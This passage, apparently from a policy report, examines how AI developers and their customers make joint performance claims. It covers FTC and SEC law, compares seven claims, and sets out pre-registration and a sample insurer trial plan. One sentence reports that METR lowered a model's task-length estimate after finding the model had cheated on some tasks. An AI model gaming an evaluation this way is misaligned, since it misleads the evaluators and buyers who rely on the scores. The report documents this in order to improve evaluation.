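The guides do not have the force of law, so the FTC has to show that an advertisement violated Section 5 itself. The agency has also lost some of its enforcement tools. A 2021 Supreme Court decision removed its main way of recovering money from first-time offenders. On 20 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned an FTC order against Intuit over advertisements for "free" tax software. The court held that the agency must bring deceptive-advertising claims in federal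 court instead of before its own judges, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Holds Deceptive Advertising Claims Must Be Adjudicated in Federal Court* (2026).

The Fifth Circuit's ruling binds only that circuit, as Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) notes. But a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a developer that sells across the country could probably appeal there. The FTC can still sue in federal court, but that is slower and more expensive, so it may be less willing to bring small cases like Workado's.

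The FTC's latest AI policy, a statement proposed in July 2026, warns that companies that "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with state laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the FTC to withdraw it, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. The proposal concerns what a model tells its users, and the duty to have evidence for claims about a model's performance has not changed.

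### What investors are owed

Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to statements connected with the purchase or sale of securities such as shares. It prohibits false statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and half-truths that mislead by leaving such facts out. A speaker violates the rule only if they knew the statement was misleading or were reckless about whether it was.

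The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that complete silence does not break this part of the rule. A developer therefore does not break it by leaving out 19 failed pilots unless its description of the twentieth implies that the others went well.

In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle the SEC's first cases over exaggerated AI claims. Delphia had falsely told clients that its AI used their data to help choose investments. The SEC relied on rules that protect advisers' clients and don't apply to ordinary software companies.

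The Presto Automation case is closer to a joint claim. Presto was a listed company that sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had claimed its software eliminated human order-taking, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto to stop such violations but did not fine it. Klarna left out the equivalent number, the share of chats that its assistant finished without a person, though its estimate of 700 agents may have allowed for the chats that needed one.

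Rule 10b-5 also protects people who invest in private companies. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that Saniger had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed most purchases, when contractors did the work and the automation rate was effectively zero. In all these cases, the authorities alleged that the AI did little or none of what the company had described. A company would be much harder to prosecute for choosing a flattering baseline or claiming an imprecise 50-fold gain.

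When a company sells shares to the public, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over important errors in the registration statement, the document the company files before the sale, without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks handling the sale are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

In a registration statement filed in October 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, Infobae reported in October. A company decides for itself how much to check a figure it publishes in a blog post, but when the figure is in a registration statement, the underwriting banks also have a reason to ask how it was counted.

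Listed companies must also report transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest. OpenAI was private when it built a custom model for Retro, so it had no such duty. A listed company in its position would probably have had to describe the arrangement and its chief executive's interest in it. Private developers don't have to publish regular accounts either, so outsiders have little to compare their announcements with.

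### Laws on advanced AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar prohibition.

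These laws do not cover a joint claim that an AI system is useful. A claim that a model is dangerous could come closer to being covered, because a developer can mislead people about risk by exaggerating it. Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview might be covered if they concerned attacks on that scale, but the good-faith exemption would probably protect an honest estimate that later proved too high.

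The new audit requirements also concern safety. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. That commitment is voluntary. An auditor who checks a company's safety controls has no reason to check a claim that a customer's staff saved 26 minutes a day.

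### Europe

A 2006 European Union directive on misleading advertising between businesses covers advertising that deceives its audience and is likely to affect their economic behaviour or harm a competitor. National authorities and courts enforce it, and courts can require an advertiser to prove its factual claims. The directive lacks the detailed consumer rules against misleading omissions and paid articles that hide the payment, although some countries give businesses more protection. Britain has similar regulations from 2008.

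### Which faults are unlawful

American law treats the faults found in joint claims very differently.

| Fault | Position in American law |
|---|---|
| A performance figure with no evidence behind it | Unlawful in advertising, and possibly securities fraud |
| Accurate figures that create a false overall impression | Unlawful in principle, but harder to prove when the buyers are experts |
| A shareholding, discount or payment that readers would not expect | Lawful in advertising if clearly disclosed |
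| A story from an unusually successful customer | Lawful in consumer advertising if the typical result appears too; unclear for business customers |
| A weak or borrowed baseline, openly described | No specific rule |
| Failed pilots that nobody mentions | No general duty to report them, unless they make the published claim misleading |
| Refusal to release data or permit an outside test | No general rule |

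The last three faults make a claim hard to check, and they are mostly legal. A regulator can demand the evidence during an investigation, and a competitor can obtain some of it in a lawsuit, but an official deciding whether to buy the product has no general right to see it.

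## What a policymaker could ask for before relying on a joint claim

A joint claim can reach government months after the announcement, in a document that omits most of what an official would need to judge it. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures*, a 16-page report on AI in medicine and biology that ends with requests to policymakers. One page describes the company's work with Ginkgo and Retro. OpenAI wrote that the Ginkgo collaboration had tested more than 36,000 conditions over six rounds and cut the cost of producing protein by 40%.

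An official who read only that page would not learn that the comparison was with another group's published figure, or that the 40% applied to a single fluorescent protein. The page also repeated a mistake from OpenAI's February announcement, which credited the whole project's 36,000 tests to the six rounds. OpenAI gave no result for Retro and did not mention Altman's investment, which it had disclosed in August 2025.

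OpenAI asked policymakers to make health data easier to use for AI research, with privacy protections, and to give universities and national laboratories lasting access to advanced AI. It also asked for more training in AI skills and public investment in computing power, energy and automated laboratories. OpenAI sells the models and Ginkgo sells automated laboratories, so both would gain if governments agreed. OpenAI showed the report first to Axios, which wrote in *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* that the report "functions as a policy pitch". On 16 April OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research. Its first users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes on Google With New AI Model Aimed at Drug Discovery* (2026). OpenAI has also asked the White House science office to give American researchers more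 computing power.

Companies are entitled to lobby, but the April report does not help an official tell well-tested results from those only the partners have checked. Some of its evidence is much stronger than the 40%. OpenAI cited a study of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than comparable peers. OpenAI also acknowledged that, as of mid-2025, no AI-designed drug had completed the last stage of clinical trials.

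### Seven claims compared

The table applies six questions to the joint claims in the earlier sections. "No" means no public record of the item appears to exist. Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic is left out because it does not appear to have produced a public report yet.

| Joint claim | Stake disclosed, and where | Baseline measured side by side | Headline figure can be rebuilt | Materials released | Plan public in advance | Repeated by someone independent |
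|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna and OpenAI: work of 700 agents | Only in a third company's Swedish notice | No | No | None | No | No |
| Retro and OpenAI: 50-fold more markers | At the end of the announcement, without the amount | Yes, but possibly close to zero | No | No sequences or raw data | No | No |
| Red Queen Bio and OpenAI: 79-fold more clones | Not in the announcement | Yes, an unmodified kit | Partly | Most of the method | No | No |
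| Ginkgo and OpenAI: 40% lower cost | Employers and funding in the paper, nothing on shares | No, a published figure | Yes | Recipes, DNA sequence, software | No | No |
| Anthropic and Glasswing partners: thousands of flaws | Amazon's and Google's stakes not in the announcement | No | Not at launch, partly since | Hashes, then details after repair | No | Partly, by software maintainers |
| GitHub and Accenture: 84% more successful builds | Seller and customer named | Yes, by random assignment | No | A later paper, no data | No, registered afterwards | No |
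| Penda and OpenAI: 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Funding in the paper and the announcement | Yes, by random assignment | No, patients' records are private | Code, model instructions, rating forms | Yes, for PATH's later trial | Yes, by PATH's trial |

The joint claims rarely had both a good comparison and open materials. Ginkgo released the most but took its baseline from elsewhere, while GitHub and Penda had random control groups but did not release the records behind their figures. Penda is the only case that was independently repeated in full, and the only one with a plan that outsiders could read before the results came in.

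Many of the gaps would have been easy to fill. The Red Queen Bio claim needed a clause about OpenAI's investment, the Ginkgo claim four more test tubes, and the GitHub claim one percentage that the company must already have had. Providing Retro's sequences, which may have commercial value, or Penda's patient records would be harder.

### Which remedy fixes which fault

Pre-registration is the remedy when a company chooses its measure after seeing the results. AI makes this choice unusually easy because a test can be rerun in seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation that tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull later estimates towards it. The simulation combined nine models, three sets of background instructions, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting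 the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme answers, giving 2,430 versions of one experiment.

All versions of the anchoring test were defensible. In some, the models showed the opposite of anchoring. In others they showed none, and in others they scored above 1.0 on an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. By reporting only a few chosen versions, a researcher could have supported any of these conclusions. A company testing a customer-service agent has similar freedom to choose the model, the instructions and which conversations count. If it files those choices before the test, readers can tell whether the announced version is the planned one.

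A public list of all pilots would stop a company from running 20 and announcing only the one that worked, provided that each pilot is listed before it starts and stays listed whatever the result. Pre-registration alone does not prevent this. Developers have little reason to keep such a list, but their customers could keep one. A government, for example, could list every pilot in its own departments without the developer's agreement.

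When outsiders cannot reproduce a figure, the remedy is to release the data behind it. Often a few counts are enough, as they would have been for Klarna's 700 agents. Details are commonly missing even from ordinary tests of AI models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The gap was largest in developers' reports on their own models.

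A policymaker could ask for an independent replication with new measurements, which is needed to find errors and biases that the parties cannot see. If Ginkgo's protein standard was wrong, for example, anyone who recalculates the cost from its released data will get the same wrong answer. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test in their collection. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also recommends independent evaluation to address conflicts of interest, which better methods cannot remove.

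Disclosing a stake gives readers a reason to discount a claim, but no further evidence for judging it. A reader who knows that Altman put $180 million into Retro still doesn't know which marker rose 50-fold, on which day, or from what level. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because it takes only a sentence and warns readers that they need the other evidence.

### A registration for a claims-handling agent

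Suppose an insurer wants to test an AI agent on household water-damage claims and announce the result with the agent's developer. The invented entry below combines the usual contents of a medical trial registration with items Vaccaro recommends for AI systems, such as the exact model version and the history of earlier tests.

| Item | What the insurer files before the first claim arrives |
|---|---|
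| System tested | Agent version 4.2, running on the model snapshot of 1 February 2027, with its instructions, tools and spending limit attached. The developer keeps this version running until the trial ends. |
| Earlier tests | Three previous versions, each tried on the same 500 closed claims. All results attached. |
| Claims included | Every water-damage claim under £10,000 from 1 March 2027, until the total reaches 4,200. The insurer expects 700 a week. |
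| Random assignment | A university assigns each new claim to the agent or the usual team with equal probability. A claim stays in its group for the analysis even if a person takes over from the agent. |
| Main measure | The share of claims that the insurer settles within 14 days and nobody reopens, appeals or corrects in the next 30. A withdrawn claim counts as a failure, because the customer may have given up. |
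| Other measures | Cost per claim, customer satisfaction and wrongful refusals. The university reports all three. |
| Sample size | 2,100 claims in each group. |
| Stopping rule | Reviewers who don't know the groups check every refusal. After 2,100 claims the university compares wrongful refusals, and stops the trial if they are more common with the agent (p below 0.01). Nobody stops the trial early for a good result. |
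| Publication | The university posts the full results within 60 days of the last follow-up, whatever they show. Any press release leads with the main measure. If the trial stops early, the university posts the reason and the data so far. |
| Data | The university holds anonymised records for five years and lets other researchers analyse them. The two companies see no results until the university posts them. |
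| Interests | The insurer pays 60% of the list price and owns no shares in the developer. The developer pays the university's costs. |

The sample size comes from a standard formula for comparing two percentages:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of claims in each group, p₁ is the usual team's success rate and p₂ is the lowest success rate that would make the agent worth buying. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. Suppose the usual team succeeded on 60% of last year's claims and the insurer needs at least 65% with the agent. The formula gives 10.5 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,960 claims per group. Using 2,100 per group is enough even if last year's rate is a poor guide, because a five-point gain is hardest to detect when the rates are near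 50%, and detecting it there takes just under 2,100.

Detecting a smaller gain takes a far larger trial, about 12,500 claims per group for an improvement of two points. A company might therefore be tempted to assume a large gain to keep its trial small, and outsiders can see that assumption in the filed calculation.

Because the plan is fixed, a reader can calculate how much evidence a result provides. If the agent adds five points, the trial has a 90% chance of showing a significant gain. If the agent makes no difference, the chance is 2.5% (the other half of the 5% error rate is false losses). A significant gain would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 36 and raise a reader's belief in a five-point gain from 30% to about 94%. Without a significant gain, that belief would fall from 30% to about 4%, although a smaller gain would remain possible. A disappointing result is almost as informative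 as a good one, so the entry specifies in advance who will publish it.

The stopping rule keeps these figures valid. If the companies checked the main measure five times at equal intervals and stopped at the first significant difference, the chance of finding a difference where none exists would rise from 5% to about 14%. Checking wrongful refusals early protects customers without giving the agent extra chances to succeed on the main measure.

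A company could still run a test in secret and register it afterwards as if it were new. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a step-by-step protocol for evaluating AI systems, suggests letting outsiders comment on the plan before the test. If a reviewer asked for even a small change, it would cause problems for a company that had already run the test. In the insurer's trial, the university assigns the claims as they arrive, so neither company could have run the trial beforehand.

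Carro and colleagues also let evaluators depart from the plan if they explain why in the final report. Their examples include a plan for testing a customer-service agent. They caution that their protocol suits tests of an AI system better than studies of how AI affects people, which should borrow from psychology and the social sciences. The insurer's trial is partly a study of the second kind, because staff take over some insurance claims from the agent.

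### Objections

**Trade secrets.** The agent's instructions may be the most valuable thing its developer owns, and competitors could learn from a filed plan which customers the developer is courting. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to file a plan privately with a trusted third party. The developer could also publish a hash of its instructions, as Anthropic did with its unpublished findings. But if the plan's existence is secret, a company can file 20 plans and reveal only the successful one. The plan's title, its date and the name of its holder should therefore be public from the start.

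For data that contain secrets, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only some members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that a developer that wants to protect a test could give it to an outside organisation, which would run it on many models and publish only the scores.

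For privacy reasons, Penda could not publish its patients' notes, and an insurer cannot publish its customers' claims. A secure data room partly solves this problem. Approved researchers analyse the records on the host's computers, and the host checks that the tables they take away don't identify anyone. A statistician with that access could have recalculated Penda's 16%. Data rooms are slow and expensive to run, so they suit claims that many people will rely on. Privacy is a weak excuse for withholding totals, since the share of Accenture's builds that succeeded doesn't identify any programmer.

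**Biological and security hazards.** Some details would help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, and enough detail for others to repeat an evaluation where that is feasible. The UK AI Security Institute notes that this advice still allows evaluators to withhold sensitive material, such as data on chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A staged release follows the same logic, with the company publishing its method and totals at once, giving hazardous details to a few trusted testers, and publishing the rest when the danger has passed. Among the seven joint claims, only Project Glasswing had a strong reason to withhold details because of such hazards.

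**Time and expense.** Writing a plan takes days and running a trial takes months, but the insurer would have handled all 4,200 claims anyway. The main extra expenses are the university, whose costs the developer pays, and the reviewers, who would need about 210 hours if a tenth of the claims were refused and each refusal took half an hour to check. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol takes more work than writing a report at the end, and they advise against it for urgent, routine or purely exploratory tests. They think it is most valuable when people will treat the result as evidence.

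Small companies might still struggle to pay for an outside evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pool money in a fund, beginning with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The fund would weaken the link between one developer and its evaluator, but the developers could still jointly influence the choice of evaluators if their industry body ran the fund.

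Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, economists who doubted that registering an experiment on an AI model was worth the trouble when running it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments most need registration, because researchers can run thousands and report one. Publishing the code does not solve this, because it lets others repeat the final experiment but does not show what the researchers tried first.

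The developer might release a new model before the insurer's trial ends, because the last claim would close about 12 weeks after the first arrived. The insurer could instead run the trial continuously, always sending a random 20% of claims to the usual team and comparing each new version with that group. Only the version number in the plan would change. Unequal groups are less efficient, so each version would need about 6,560 claims, which would take a little over nine weeks to arrive. That is fast enough for a product that changes every three months.

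When changes come faster, each result needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. An expired result would still be a useful record of how closely the developer's announcements match test results.

### Who is proposing what

Most existing proposals concern tests of models, not claims about customers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) in July to help outside evaluators. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance covers tests that software scores without direct human judgement. That would exclude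 a trial in which reviewers check refused insurance claims. The American standards agency NIST has started a programme of independent evaluations on data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards system gathers scattered results into one searchable record and flags what is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state what result would have changed their conclusion. They earn full credit only if they also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance. A policymaker could ask the same question about a joint claim, since a company that can't say what result would have changed its conclusion probably wasn't testing the claim.

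*Reproducibility* (2025) recommends compulsory pre-registration for AI research. This would need the agreement of conferences and journals, whose rules would not cover press releases. Pre-registration is workable in this field, since at least one recent audit of AI capability claims, *Frontier Lag* (2026), followed a registered plan and listed its deviations from that plan.

Developers have also published proposals. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report which claim they tested, the exact system and budget they used, and how they checked for misleading scores. In one of its examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after people found that the model had cheated on some tasks.

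OpenAI also recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same when comparing two systems. The advice is for tests of AI models, but Ginkgo and OpenAI did not meet that standard when they compared their recipe with another laboratory's figure. OpenAI's list of what evaluators should report does not include who paid them or whether they registered a plan.

The most detailed institutional proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to use confidential information to verify leading developers' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors can rule out serious deception. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and consider the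 top two not yet feasible.

The proposed safeguards for auditors' independence would address many of the objections to Accenture's role at Anthropic. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, such as METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, so some of them stand to gain work if audits become common. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as useful "in appropriate contexts".

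*Accelerate AI Trust*, by Vulcano, Holmes and colleagues, proposes a registry of how AI tools perform when researchers use them to run clinical trials. This is the closest proposal to a public list of pilots. No comparable registry appears to exist for ordinary business software.

A government could start a registry of pilots through its own purchases. Brundage and colleagues suggest writing audit requirements into public procurement, and the same contracts could require a developer to register any pilot it intends to cite and to let the department publish the result. Medicine's experience with trial registries suggests that sponsors comply when they need something in return, as a developer seeking a government contract does.

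### What each kind of evidence can justify

How much evidence to demand depends on the consequences of being wrong. Installing security updates is sensible even if the warning was exaggerated, but an insurer that lays off its claims staff because of an exaggerated estimate of savings will find that hard to reverse. The scale below applies to claims of benefit.

| Evidence | Example | What it can justify |
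|---|---|---|
| A press quotation, or a figure without a method | Klarna's 700 agents | Asking the companies for their evidence |
| A method and figures that outsiders can rebuild | Ginkgo's cheaper protein | A small test of one's own |
| A randomised trial without a registered plan | Copilot at Accenture | A larger pilot with a control group |
| A registered trial run by the companies, with all results published | None of the seven | A limited purchase with the right to cancel |
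| A registered trial run by an independent team | PATH's trial at Penda | Wide use in similar settings, if the main measure improved |
| The same result from a second independent team elsewhere | None of the seven | Budgets, staffing plans or regulations that assume the gain |

PATH's trial meets the fifth standard of evidence but found no clear benefit to patients, so it does not justify wide use on that ground. The Ginkgo result would justify a public laboratory spending a few days testing the new recipe against the old one. A national investment in automated laboratories, which OpenAI requested on the page after it described that result, would need much stronger evidence.
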